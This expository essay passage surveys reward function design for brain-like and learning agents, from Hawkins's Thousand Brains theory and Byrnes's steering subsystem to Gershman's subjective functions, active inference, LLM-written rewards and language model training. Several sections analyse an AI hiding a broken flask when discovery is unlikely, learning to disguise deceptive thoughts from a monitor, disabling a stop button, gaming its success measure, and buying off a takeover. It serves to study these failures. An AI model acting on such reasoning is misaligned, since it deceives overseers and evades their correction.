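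In the same book, Hawkins compares intelligence to a map. A map can show the way to a town, but "on its own it has no goals or drives", and anyone who wants an intelligent machine to have goals must design them in. He repeated the argument in a 2025 interview (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 281*). He conceded that raiders could use a map to find a town and burn it, but said the danger would come from the raiders. He therefore thinks the risk of AI comes from the tasks people assign to it, and he dismisses the idea that a copy of the neocortex would start wanting things and run out of control.

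Good evidence supports part of this. In 2024 Hawkins founded a nonprofit, the Thousand Brains Project, to turn the theory into software. Its developers hold that mammals learn models of the world without needing rewards, and the project's *FAQ* cites Edward Tolman's experiments with rats. In the best-known one, hungry rats wandered through a maze for ten days without finding food, and kept entering dead ends. On the eleventh day they found food at the end. Within a day or two they were making as few wrong turns as rats that had found food there all along, so they must have been learning the layout while they wandered. But what they had learned made little difference to where they went until the maze contained something they wanted.

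### Where Monty's goals come from

The project's software, Monty, is named after Mountcastle. Its *sensor modules* convert input from a camera or touch sensor into a common format. Its *learning modules*, the counterparts of cortical columns, build three-dimensional models of objects, and a *motor system* moves the sensors. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested Monty on a standard set of household objects. It had to identify each object and its orientation.

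Every learning module contains a *goal-state generator*, which proposes a state for Monty to bring about. If Monty hasn't determined whether it is touching a mug or a bowl, for example, a module might propose moving the sensor to where the mug's handle would be. The developers gave each module its own generator because they don't expect any single region to be in charge of planning, as one of them explained in *Modelling goal-defined behavior through model-based policy recursion*.

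In the project's forum thread *Does Monty Need a Motivation to Drive Model Learning?*, a beginner, xiaowenhao, asked what replaces the biological drives that the theory assigns to the older parts of the brain. Niels Leadholm replied that Monty currently moves either to learn an object or to recognize one, and that the developers built both aims into its movement policies. He thought later versions would probably keep something similar as a default for when a module has no outside instructions.

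This objective is small, and harmless while Monty can only run a sensor over a mug. But it weakens the comparison with a map, because a printed map doesn't gather its own data. In Hawkins's theory, the neocortex learns through movement, so a machine built on that theory needs some basis for choosing its movements before it has a map to consult.

Leadholm expects modules in later versions of Monty to pass goals to one another. A module with the goal of reducing mental fatigue might give the coffee-machine module the goal "brewed coffee is in the machine". The coffee-machine module would then set goals for other modules or for the motor system. He wrote that the brain's top goal probably comes from evolutionarily old structures such as the hypothalamus, and that an outside source, such as a human programmer, might set Monty's. Leadholm and colleagues leave combining Monty's models with reinforcement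 learning to future research.

Monty has a detailed mechanism for dividing up goals but nothing that supplies the top-level goal. Suppose the laboratory robot ran on a future version, with "the flask is in room 12" as its top-level goal. The modules for corridors, elevators and door handles could each work perfectly, and the robot could still deliver a cracked flask or disable the stop button on the way, because the goal state covers neither the flask's condition nor the button. The programmer would be in much the same position as the experimenters who gave V-JEPA 2 a photograph of the result they wanted.

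Dileep George co-founded Numenta with Hawkins and left in 2010 to co-found Vicarious, which DeepMind acquired in 2022. Like Hawkins, he thinks the way to reach AGI is through the neocortex's learning algorithm, and he compares today's language models to airships, which did well until airplanes overtook them. His group at Vicarious built a vision system that could solve text CAPTCHAs after seeing relatively few examples. Another program, Schema Networks, learned rules of cause and effect in the video game Breakout and planned backward from the goal of scoring points, which the game supplied. Byrnes agrees with George about much of how the cortex works and has written replies to several positions George might hold, but he could not recall George ever discussing what goals an AGI would have.

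### A learning part and a steering part

Byrnes divides the brain much as Hawkins does but thinks both parts matter. In his account, a *learning subsystem* starts out knowing almost nothing and learns from experience. It includes the cortex, the striatum, the cerebellum and most of the amygdala, and he estimates that it makes up about 96% of the human brain by volume. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a *steering subsystem*. The genome specifies its wiring in detail, and it supplies the reward function.

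The two work in a loop. The cortex produces a thought, such as a plan to eat the last slice of cake. A set of learned predictors, which Byrnes calls thought assessors, use that thought to estimate what the steering subsystem is about to do, such as release saliva or flinch. The steering subsystem needs no concept of cake, because it issues a reward by combining these estimates with its own information, such as how hungry the body is. If the reward is high enough, the person acts on the thought, and what happens next corrects the predictors.

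In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins calls the old brain an ignorant brute, blames it for greed, racism and the urge to dominate, and hopes that the neocortex can imagine a better future and act to bring it about. Byrnes objects that an intelligent model could just as well imagine a worse future, and that the hypothalamus and brainstem have as much to do with generosity, curiosity and the love of beauty as with dominance. Hawkins says in the interview that he most wants to preserve humanity's knowledge, if necessary without its biology, but by the map argument, a model of the world can't be the source of that wish.

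Experiments on rodents favor Byrnes's reading, at least for simple kinds of social behavior. In 2011 Dayu Lin, David Anderson and colleagues used light to activate cells in one part of the hypothalamus of male mice, and the mice attacked females and even an inflated glove. In 2014 Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues did the same with a different group of hypothalamic cells. Virgin males, which often kill pups, stopped attacking them and began to groom them. Mothers and fathers neglected their young after the researchers destroyed these cells. Dulac's group reported in 2025 that other cells nearby become active when a mouse is isolated and make it seek company, and that touch is important for satisfying this need.

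A mouse grooming a pup is very different from a person giving money to strangers. Activating a group of cells shows only that they can trigger a behavior, and the cortex may do much to shape when it occurs and toward whom. But these results are hard to reconcile with the view that vices come from the old part of the brain and virtues from the new part. *Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution* (2026) criticizes cortex-centered neuroscience on different grounds, arguing that the cortex doesn't control behavior directly and works through older motor centers that remain essential. This argument concerns movement more than reward, but it suggests that we shouldn't expect the neocortex to work well with everything beneath it removed.

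### How a genome can specify a drive

The genome faces a version of LeCun's difficulty because it has to specify, for example, a drive toward other people in a brain that has not yet learned what people are. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016), Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed that the brain minimizes many different cost functions, which differ between regions and change as a child develops. Some of these functions can be crude because they only need to get learning started.

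One of their examples is how infants learn to recognize hands, which vary too much in appearance for a simple built-in detector. Shimon Ullman and colleagues had shown in 2012 that a program could learn to find hands in video by starting from a rule simple enough to be innate. The program looked for something that moved up to a stationary object and made it move, which is usually a hand. Once it could find hands, it could learn to tell which way people were looking, because people tend to look at what they are picking up.

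A biological drive must also depend on the state of the body, since water is worth more to a thirsty animal. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin suggested a formula for this in 2014:

r = D(before) − D(after)

where D is how far the body is from its preferred state. Suppose an animal is 5 units short of water and a drink supplies 3. The distance falls from 5 to 2, so the reward is 3. If the animal is only 1 unit short, the same drink leaves it 2 units over, and the reward is 1 − 2 = −1. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, discuss theories of this kind, in which animals compare their current internal state with a desired one, and list the origin of the reward function among the open problems for reinforcement learning as a model of animal behavior.

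People disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning. Byrnes, replying to a reader, said that much of the disagreement is over the definition. No brain runs the algorithms in current machine-learning papers. But psychologists used the word "reinforcement" long before computer scientists did, to describe how animals repeat what has worked out well, and Byrnes's argument relies only on this broader sense.

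### An experiment on where rewards come from

Evolution shaped the brain's reward function by selecting only for reproductive success. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto imitated this process in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They distinguished fitness, which measures how well an agent's whole life went, from reward, which the agent learns from while it is alive. Textbooks usually merge the two. They then searched for the reward function that produced the fittest agents.

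In one of their experiments, an agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for every step on which it isn't hungry. Eating relieves its hunger for one step, but has no effect if it is thirsty. After drinking, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. A candidate reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. For each candidate, they simulated many lifetimes of an agent that began with no knowledge and learned from that reward, and recorded the average fitness.

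The best reward functions treated thirst as bad as well as hunger, even though thirst doesn't count toward fitness. They did better than the obvious candidate, fitness itself, which only rewards the agent for not being hungry. The benefit is easy to see when food and water are in opposite corners, ten moves apart. An agent that has just had a drink has only a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of reaching the food before it is thirsty again. If only eating is rewarded, the agent gets nothing when it drinks, and has to learn that water is useful from a reward that comes ten moves later or not at all. With a small penalty for thirst, it learns this immediately.

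Including the value of water as a means in the reward would be the mistake Van Roy warns against if the numbers were wrong. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step without thirst and another 1 for each step without hunger. If we ignore the grid's walls, it would earn about 0.91 per step by staying beside the water for life and about 0.77 by making trips for food, so it would stay and have a fitness of zero. The search avoids such rewards because it scores every candidate reward by the agent's fitness at the end of a life, which a designer working by intuition usually doesn't do.

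In follow-up work in 2010, Jonathan Sorg, Singh and Lewis traced the advantage to the agent's limitations. An agent with unlimited ability to learn and plan would do best with fitness as its reward, and the extra terms compensate for what a real agent can't do. Which reward function works well therefore depends on both the learner and its environment. People's taste for sugar, for example, probably served them well when sugar was scarce, but it hasn't adjusted now that sugar is plentiful.

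### Why evolution's method is hard to copy

A computer can simulate a lifetime on the grid very quickly. For a general intelligence that learned as people do, testing a reward function would mean raising an agent from scratch each time. Testing 1,000 reward functions on 100 agents each, for 20 simulated years, would take 2 million agent-years. Even at 1,000 times the speed of life, that would occupy 2,000 machines for a year. Evolution could run a search this large because it had an entire planet and hundreds of millions of years.

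The search also needs a measure of fitness. Singh, Lewis and Barto could write theirs in one line. Someone who wanted an agent that cares about people would have to score each agent's whole lifetime on how much it cared, including how it behaved when nobody could check. This is easier than writing the reward, because the score isn't needed until the end, as with Byrnes's reward button. But an agent that behaved well only because it expected to be scored would also pass. Natural selection isn't a good model either, because it produced both sympathy and cruelty in the same species.

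A commenter on Byrnes's work suggested letting agents live together in simulated worlds and searching automatically for the reward functions that make them cooperate. Byrnes replied, as he does to Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward, that someone first has to find a set of reward functions that includes good ones, which will take more theory. He does expect to need trial and error for the details. Human drives vary in strength from person to person, and people at either extreme often have serious psychological problems, so the right settings probably can't be worked out in advance. But the test world will always differ from the real one, and an agent raised among other AIs might learn to feel compassion for AIs and none for humans.

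### The call for a field of reward function design

In *We need a field of reward function design* (December 2025), Byrnes argues for studying reward functions directly. He says that "approximately nobody" working between neuroscience and AI studies the brain's reward function itself, as opposed to how the brain learns from it. That is an exaggeration, given Singh's experiment and the paper by Juechems and Summerfield, but others have noticed the imbalance. Molinaro (2023) writes in a review that computational theories of learning often take goals as given. Byrnes considers the proposals of Silver and Sutton, LeCun and Hawkins badly flawed, but credits the researchers for at least having proposals.

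He wants the new field to focus on how the human reward function makes many people kind, at least some of the time. If researchers understood this, they might be able to write a similar function for a machine.

His main obstacle is that a programmer might intend a negative reward for lying, but the program can apply it only when someone detects the lie. For example, if the laboratory robot breaks a flask, it loses 3 points for reporting the breakage. If it hides the pieces instead, it loses 10 points if the staff find them and none otherwise. The second column of this table gives the expected score for hiding them.

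| Chance the staff find out | Hiding, ordinary reward | Hiding, with a penalty of 5 for the deceptive thought | The same penalty, applied one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | −10 | −5.5 |
| 20% | −2 | −7 | −2.5 |
| 1% | −0.1 | −5.1 | −0.6 |

Under the ordinary reward, the robot reports the breakage when the staff have a 50% chance of finding out, and hides it when the chance is 20% or less. Doubling the penalty for getting caught to 20 would lower the threshold for reporting from 30% to 15%, but the robot would still hide breakages below that threshold. A robot that trains long enough under this reward learns to estimate the chance of discovery.

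In a companion post, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls this kind of reward *behaviorist*, meaning that it depends only on what the agent visibly does and on the state of the outside world. He argues that behaviorist rewards will eventually produce agents that act cooperative while watching for a chance to do otherwise, and that nearly every reward function in the literature is behaviorist. A *non-behaviorist* reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. The usual example in machine learning is curiosity, where the reward for an event depends on what the agent expected. The third column of the table adds a non-behaviorist penalty of 5 whenever the robot thinks about deceiving the staff. With this penalty, the robot reports the breakage no matter how unlikely discovery is.

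### How a reward for thoughts might produce compassion

Byrnes illustrates the difference with a thought experiment. An all-powerful being offers him a button that would save 100,000 people from HIV but put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away ever to affect him. He presses it. The offers get worse each day, until one would destroy a planet of happy aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for his spouse. He refuses, even though nobody would ever find out. An agent with a behaviorist reward would have learned from the earlier offers that it benefits from harming others when it faces no consequences. Byrnes doesn't learn this, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself, much like stubbing a toe.

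He uses spiders to explain how a brain could work this way. The genome can build a rough detector for a big spider in view, but not for the belief that a spider is somewhere in the room. If only the detector produced a negative reward, a person who closed their eyes would feel better and gradually learn that unseen spiders are fine. But suppose a predictor between the cortex and the reward function learns which thoughts go along with seeing spiders. The belief resembles the sight closely enough to trigger the predictor, so the person gets a real negative reward even with their eyes shut.

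He thinks compassion uses a similar arrangement. The brainstem has rough built-in detectors for human faces, voices and touch. While they fire, a predictor learns which cortical activity goes with the presence of another person. It stops learning when they stop firing, but it keeps running. Thinking about a distant friend in pain then triggers the predictor, and the steering subsystem responds as it would if the friend were there. The pause in learning is necessary because the predictor would otherwise learn that no face or voice follows these thoughts, and would stop responding to them.

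Approval could work in the same way. Byrnes suggests that people get a small reward from imagining how they look to those they admire, perhaps 10,000 times a day, and that this is what pride is. He thinks this matters for safety because the reward comes from what someone is doing and thinking at the time. Someone who is proud of being honest has a reason to be honest now, rather than a plan to make the world more honest, and the pride doesn't directly give them a reason to seek power. The same drive can make people cruel. In his example, someone feels proud of mocking a stranger's skinny jeans because his friends prefer baggy ones.

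### What is missing

Byrnes presents these ideas as hypotheses that need much more experimental data, including maps of the brain's wiring. No one has written the reward function in code. For a machine, engineers would have to choose the built-in detectors, decide when the predictor should learn, and set the strength of each drive. An agent that keeps adjusting its desires to fit the reward will find the reward's errors, but pausing the learning early leaves the agent with whatever desires it had at that point. Those desires may depend on accidents of its training and may not extend sensibly to new situations. Byrnes says he has no elegant solution to this problem.

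A reward for thoughts also depends on how accurately a program can read them. In the last column of the table, the penalty applies to one deceptive thought in ten, and the robot goes back to hiding the pieces when the chance of discovery is 20%. Training can make the program less accurate, because a robot penalized for thoughts that look deceptive may learn to think about deception in a form the program doesn't recognize. Many safety researchers therefore advise against using such programs in training at all. Byrnes defended the practice in February 2026, in a post whose title calls the defense "highly contingent".

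The brain may partly avoid this problem, because the predictor keeps learning from contact with real people and so has some chance of keeping up with the cortex. But the brain doesn't avoid it completely. People avoid thinking about where their meat comes from, and soldiers learn to think of the enemy as vermin. These are ways of getting a harmful thought past the predictor, and a machine with the same reward function that was better than people at finding them would have less compassion in practice.

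### Doubts from readers

To motivate his project, Byrnes points out that a person learns to drive in about a week, while self-driving cars took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion, and concludes that brain-like agents deserve serious attention. Several readers questioned this comparison. One replied that the person has already had more than a dozen years of experience of the world, including of cars, and that engineers have spent a century redesigning roads, signs and vehicles to suit human drivers. Another added that little of the remaining gap seems to be due to the human reward function. These objections weaken the case that brain-like agents are the likely route to AGI, but they don't affect the argument about what such agents would need if someone built them.

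Another reader thought the idea also applied to language models. A second model often sets the reward during their training by scoring answers against a written document. This reader saw little research on how a different reward would change the result.

The most ambitious alternative came from a commenter who drew on work by the philosopher William MacAskill and proposed to leave the AI's goals alone and make it averse to risk. Its utility for an amount of resources w would be

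u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

which rises toward 1 and never gets there. The constant α sets how cautious the agent is. Take α = 1 per dollar, and suppose that a failed takeover leaves the agent with nothing. An attempt with an even chance of success is worth at most 0.5, however much the agent would gain, and a certain payment of 70 cents is worth slightly more. Against a 99% chance of success, people would have to pay $4.61. The commenter concluded that people could buy an AI's cooperation cheaply without knowing what it wanted, and that this reward would be impossible to game.

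The arithmetic is right, and a limit on how much an agent can gain from a gamble seems useful. The claim about gaming is too strong. The formula gives the utility of a given amount of resources, but a program still has to measure whether the agent did the work before rewarding the agent. That measurement can fail in the usual ways. The scheme also assumes that training would give the agent this attitude to risk in every situation, including a real opportunity to take over, which it would never have encountered in training.

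When the same commenter recommended other work on corrigible goals, Byrnes answered that designing a reward function and designing a motivation are different jobs. A motivation can be a sentence in English, such as "leave the humans in control", but a reward function has to be executable code, and nobody knows which numbers inside a learned world model stand for a human or for control. He added that anyone who could turn the right motivation into code should probably delete the reinforcement learning and give the code directly to the planner.

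## Agents that make their own goals

Someone who takes up juggling has a goal that nobody assigned and that isn't on any list of basic drives. Samuel Gershman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, asks how people come up with such goals and whether a machine could do the same. If it could, perhaps nobody would have to write its reward function, find measurements to base one on, or copy one from the brain.

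### Gershman's subjective functions

In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) calls an objective *exogenous* if its definition doesn't depend on the agent pursuing it. A win at chess, for example, is worth 1 to any program. An objective is *endogenous* if it depends on features of the agent, such as what it has already learned. A *subjective function* is an endogenous rule for choosing goals.

His agent works on two levels. On the lower level, it has a goal g, which is a state to reach, and it gets a reward of 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. V_g(s) is the true value of state s under that goal, and V̂_g(s) is the agent's learned estimate of it. On the upper level, the agent chooses g. The state at this level consists of the current goal and the agent's internal condition, and the subjective function is the value function at this level.

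Any function could fill that role, so Gershman lists what a good one would do. It would lead the agent to master many goals instead of cycling among a few, and to prefer goals within its reach. It would reuse calculations the agent already makes. It would also be hard to cheat, since an agent that chooses its own rewards might declare every state wonderful and stop there. Ordinary value won't do, because the agent would keep choosing whichever goal was nearest. He proposes *expected prediction error*:

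δₜ = R_g(sₜ) + γV̂_g(sₜ₊₁) − V̂_g(sₜ)

U_g(s) = expected value of δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = V_g(s) − V̂_g(s)

Here δₜ is how much better step t went than the agent had estimated. In the sum, every estimate after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, as long as the agent doesn't revise its estimates along the way. U is therefore the gap between how well the agent would do at a goal and how well it expects to do.

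Suppose the laboratory robot has four possible destinations, with these made-up values:

| Goal | V | V̂ | U = V − V̂ | Half V, half U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charger | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Fourth floor | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Roof, behind a locked door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chemical store | 0.6 | 0.1 | **0.5** | **0.55** |

The robot ignores the charger, which it can already reach reliably, and the roof, which it can't reach at all, and sets off for the chemical store. As it learns the way, V̂ rises to V, U falls to zero, and the robot turns to the fourth floor. Gershman also allows a mixture of V and U, shown in the last column, so that an agent with nothing left to learn still prefers better outcomes to worse ones. Under either rule, the robot goes to the chemical store first, regardless of what is stored there.

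The theory fits some facts about people. Gershman cites an experiment by Chu and Schulz in which four- and five-year-olds saw pencils on a wall, some within easy reach and others they had to jump for. Children told to fetch a pencil mostly took an easy one, while those invited to make a game of it tended to jump. They had chosen an odd goal, but jumping was an efficient way to pursue it.

The proposal is much less complete as a design for a machine. It has no simulation, and Gershman says that it isn't fully worked out as a practical algorithm. One difficulty is that the robot has to choose a goal before it knows V. Its best guess at V is V̂, which would make every gap zero, so it needs a second estimate of where V̂ is too low. His defense against cheating is also partial. An agent that declared every state rewarding would soon expect those rewards, and U would fall to zero. But an agent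 able to erase its own estimates could return to the fourth floor repeatedly and find it better than expected each time.

### Curiosity and practice

Older methods also let agents direct their own learning. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for finding events that its world model predicted badly, and Deepak Pathak and colleagues used a similar reward in video games in 2017. Such an agent can get stuck in front of television static, which stays unpredictable forever. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues rewarded *learning progress* instead:

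r = e(before) − e(after)

where e is the error of the agent's predictions about some activity. If the error on static is 5 today and 5 tomorrow, curiosity about errors pays 5 each day and learning progress pays nothing. In later work, *autotelic* agents generate their own goals and practice reaching them, often choosing the ones at which they are improving fastest. Gershman differs mainly in counting surprises about reward, and only pleasant ones. An agent that sought large errors of either sign might pursue goals that turned out worse than it expected.

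### Goals as expectations

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of *active inference* appears to remove the objective altogether. In this theory, an agent has a model that gives every observation a probability, and it tries to avoid improbable ones. It can do this by correcting the model or by acting to make the model's predictions come true. The theory treats having a goal as expecting to reach it. For example, someone whose model predicts a body temperature of 37 °C will find 35 °C surprising and put on a coat.

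Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, complain that the usual account of value is circular, because optimal behavior maximizes value and value is whatever optimal behavior maximizes. They show that prior beliefs about future states can replace a cost function. Their example is a car that has to park partway up a hill but is too weak to drive straight there. They gave the agent the belief that it would end up stopped at the parking place. The agent worked out how to get there, including that it had to back up the opposite slope first to gain momentum.

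The belief about the parking place did the work of a reward, and Friston and his co-authors wrote it. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, are frank about this. They note that researchers have given "hardly any attention" to how one should specify these beliefs, and that doing so "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". The conversion can be as simple as

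ln P*(o) = r(o) + constant

where P*(o) is the probability the agent gives in advance to observation o, and r(o) is the reward for it. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) describes systems that simply reuse the rewards of existing reinforcement-learning environments in this way. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) insists on a distinction, since a reward concerns an outcome and a preference is part of the agent's beliefs. That matters to a theory of the brain. It makes little difference to an engineer, who has to supply the same information either way.

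Torresan and colleagues tested four ways of supplying it. Their agents had to cross a 3-by-3 grid from one corner to the opposite one in four moves. An agent chose among courses of action π partly by their *risk*:

risk(π) = Σₜ Σₛ Q(sₜ | π) · ln[Q(sₜ | π) / P*(sₜ)]

Q is where the agent predicts it will be at step t, and P* is where it is supposed to be. When P* gave a separate target square for each step, with nearly all the probability on that square, every agent succeeded from the eighth episode on. When P* named only the final corner, the agents learned more slowly, their success rate dropped sharply around episode 50, and after that at least 60% succeeded in most episodes. But these agents discovered all six correct routes, while agents with step-by-step targets tended to stick to one.

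The drop occurs because a preference meant only to put the agent in the far corner also steers it toward unfamiliar routes. Suppose P* puts 0.92 on the final corner and 0.01 on each other square. On a route the agent knows to be correct, it is certain that it will be in the wrong square for three steps, at a risk of 4.61 each, and in the right one for the last, at 0.08, for a total of 13.9. On a route it has hardly tried, it might think every square equally likely at every step, for a risk of 1.91 per step and 7.6 in total. Lower risk is better, so the agent rates the unfamiliar route above the correct one. Torresan and colleagues found that spreading the preference over squares near the goal reduced this effect.

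### Where the expectations come from

A well-known objection to active inference is that an agent trying to avoid surprise should sit in a dark room forever. Its defenders reply that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* points out that humans don't expect to spend long periods in dark rooms, although a bat might. The review *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* adds that models differ with genes, bodies, experience and learning, so what an agent minimizes must be worked out case by case.

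This answers the objection for animals and places the objective in the model's prior expectations. The person and the bat both minimize surprise and differ only in those expectations. Friston and colleagues say that higher levels of the system shape these expectations and that natural selection shapes the highest. A robot did not evolve by natural selection, so its expectations have to come from somewhere else.

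An agent's goals could come from people's behavior or from its own experience. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021), the agent learns its preferences from experts' demonstrations, so people supply the goal by example. *Active inference* (2019) describes agents that start without clear preferences and learn them from what they observe. It counts an agent as successful if it settles into consistent behavior, whether or not it collects any reward. By that standard, a laboratory robot that saw many broken flasks in its first month, and came to expect and then seek them, would be a success. The robot would have formed this goal without anyone choosing it, but that doesn't make the goal a good one.

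An agent described as "reward-free" can also have an objective that its designers chose. *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents* (2026) uses the term for an agent whose policy learns by treating prediction error as an internal cost. The designers picked this cost function, which is one in the ordinary sense and ranks predictable outcomes above unpredictable ones.

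### Reward code written by language models

A more practical approach is to keep the reward function and have another program write it. In *The Reward Problem* (2024), Kory Mathewson of Google DeepMind argues that reinforcement learning won't work in the real world if somebody has to program a reward for every new environment first. Even the famous successes needed a lot of this work. When Sony's researchers trained an agent to race cars in the game Gran Turismo, it learned from a reward for progress around the track to follow a fast opponent safely instead of overtaking, so they added a reward for passing.

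Language models can now do much of this work. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives GPT-4 the source code of a simulated robot's environment and a sentence describing a task, and asks for a reward function in Python. It takes 16 of these programs, trains a robot on each, and scores the trained robots. It then returns the best program to GPT-4, with a summary of how each term in the reward changed during training, and asks for 16 improved versions. Five rounds in each of five runs make 400 reward functions per task. The results beat rewards written by experts on 83% of 29 tasks, and some of the rewards that did better were negatively correlated with the experts' rewards. With some staged training, Eureka also taught a simulated hand to spin a pen.

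*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the writing of rewards among three roles. An Explorer proposes unusual rewards, a Guardian makes cautious repairs to the best one so far, and an Evolver combines good ones. All three draw on a stored pool of the five best. On a scale where 0 is training on the success signal alone and 1 is training on the experts' reward, R2E averaged 2.49 over six tasks, against 1.46 for Eureka and 2.15 for *RF-Agent* (2026), which organizes the search as a tree. More than half of R2E's total comes from one task, opening a cabinet, where the experts' reward had worked badly. Its average on the other five is about 1.36, still a clear improvement on the experts' reward. These methods also require a lot of computation, since each candidate reward needs its own training run.

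In all these comparisons, something outside the language model decides which reward is best. Eureka's problem, in symbols, is to find

R* = the reward function R that maximizes F(π_R)

where π_R is the policy that results from training on R, and F is a measure of success that came with the benchmark. For a simulated four-legged "ant", for example, F is based on its forward speed. The structure is the same as in Singh, Lewis and Barto's search for rewards on the grid, with a language model proposing the candidates. It also resembles Silver and Sutton's two-level scheme, with F in place of the user's feedback.

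Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F, their measure of success, may not match what people want, and they tested an alternative. A person watched a simulated humanoid learning to run and described in words what it should do differently, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. The humanoid trained this way ran a little slower than the one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward, but its gait was safer and more stable. When 20 people compared videos of the two, a large majority preferred the slower one, which suggests that F had left out something people could easily see.

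Mathewson reaches a similar conclusion. He considers rewards that evolve, or that agents write for one another, and asks where the basic motivations of such agents would come from. He expects humans to keep supplying the rewards, and they would in any case be the final judges of whether the behavior was good. He objects to writing reward code by hand and wants better ways to turn people's judgments into rewards.

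### When moving the choice up a level helps

Each of these methods replaces the choice of a goal with the choice of a rule for choosing goals. Someone still has to choose that rule, or a rule for choosing it. Gershman acknowledges that a universal principle for selecting objectives would only postpone the problem. He thinks his own proposal avoids this because it depends on the individual agent, but "pursue the goal with the largest V − V̂" is the same instruction for every agent, and only the numbers differ. Hunger also depends on the state of an individual body, yet it is a fixed drive. Gershman himself notes that one can rewrite any such two-level problem as an ordinary one by including the agent's internal condition in the state. The rewritten problem has a single fixed reward function, which Gershman chose.

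The question may be easier to answer one level up, so a regress isn't necessarily bad. For Eureka's simpler tasks, as with Byrnes's reward button, it is easier because people only have to recognize success, such as a cup that has turned. The higher rule also requires far fewer judgments, because it scores only 400 finished robots, while the reward function scores every moment of training. At a minute of video each, a person could score the robots in under seven hours.

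The search can also find ways to score well on the higher rule without doing the task, much as planning can with a learned score model in LeCun's design. The more reward programs Eureka tries, the more likely one of them is to train a robot to get a high F by exploiting a fault in the simulator. A person watching the videos might notice. For a task such as running a hospital, a video wouldn't be enough, and F would be about as hard to write as the reward.

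A higher rule isn't easy to check just because it is short. V − V̂ is shorter than the robot's cost function in minutes and breakages, but an engineer who reads the cost function can see that it covers flasks and omits the stop button. The engineer can't tell from V − V̂ which goals the robot will pursue next month, because those depend on what it learns before then, and two robots with identical code could end up pursuing different goals. Active inference seems to do worst here if its users treat the expectations as a technical detail, because choosing them matters as much as choosing a reward function but then gets less scrutiny.

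Self-chosen goals make the most sense as a way to practice. A robot in a simulator could choose goals by learning progress or expected prediction error, and so teach itself to reach every room. Its engineers could then give it deliveries to make. The rule for choosing practice goals wouldn't have to account for what people want, because breaking a flask in the simulator does no harm. In the real building, the same rule would send the robot to the chemical store, and the engineers would have to specify where it may not go and what it may not break while it learns.

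## Language models, which get capability first and values afterwards

Companies that build language models first train a network to predict text, which gives it most of its knowledge and skill, and then train it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Language models are the largest trial so far of *deferral*, which means building the capable parts of a system first and settling its aims afterwards.

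The later training can be tiny by comparison. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). They then trained the models on about 4 billion tokens of example conversations, less than 1% as much, and after that on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The biggest companies now spend far more on later training, but mostly to make their models better at mathematics, programming and other tasks.

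### What training rewards at each stage

Companies differ in the details, and they often mix or repeat stages, but the usual ingredients are these:

| Stage | What training favors | Who supplies the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | A high probability for the token that comes next | Engineers write the formula, and the authors of books, websites and code supply the text |
| Examples | The same, for the assistant's replies only | People who write model answers, and increasingly other language models |
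| Reward model | A high score from a network trained on comparisons | People who choose between pairs of answers |
| Written principles | Agreement with a document, as a language model judges it | Company staff write the document, and the model interprets it |
| Checkable answers | Passing a test | Whoever writes the problems and the checking program |

During text prediction, or *pretraining*, the network gives a probability to every possible next token. Training lowers the average of

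loss = −ln p(next token | the tokens before it)

The loss is 0.69 if the network assigns a probability of 50% to the word that comes next, and 0.11 if it assigns 90%. This objective scores predictions without regard to what happens in the world. A network that has learned to predict well can continue a nurse's diary or a poisoner's, depending on which it is given.

The second stage, *supervised fine-tuning*, applies the same formula to example conversations but counts only the assistant's replies. Oakland University's *From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner*, a lecture on these stages, describes it as teaching the model the format of a good answer, which later training improves. Whoever writes the examples also chooses values, because an assistant trained on polite refusals will tend to refuse politely.

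A *reward model* replaces a hand-written reward with a network trained on people's choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual assumption is that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A lead of 2 points means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices people made. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model favor high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. The best policy under that penalty gives answer y a probability proportional to

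π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is its probability before this training and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives a blunt answer 90% of the time and a considerate one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2. If β is 1, the considerate answer rises to 45%, and if β is 0.5, it rises to 86%. The reward reweights answers that the model could already give, so what pretraining made likely still counts.

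Written principles reduce the number of human judgments. In one version, which Anthropic published in 2022, a language model uses a principle to compare two answers, and its choices train the reward model. Anthropic's document for its Claude models, which it calls a constitution, sets out in English how Claude should act and why. Anthropic's staff write it, but much depends on how a model applies it to cases they never considered.

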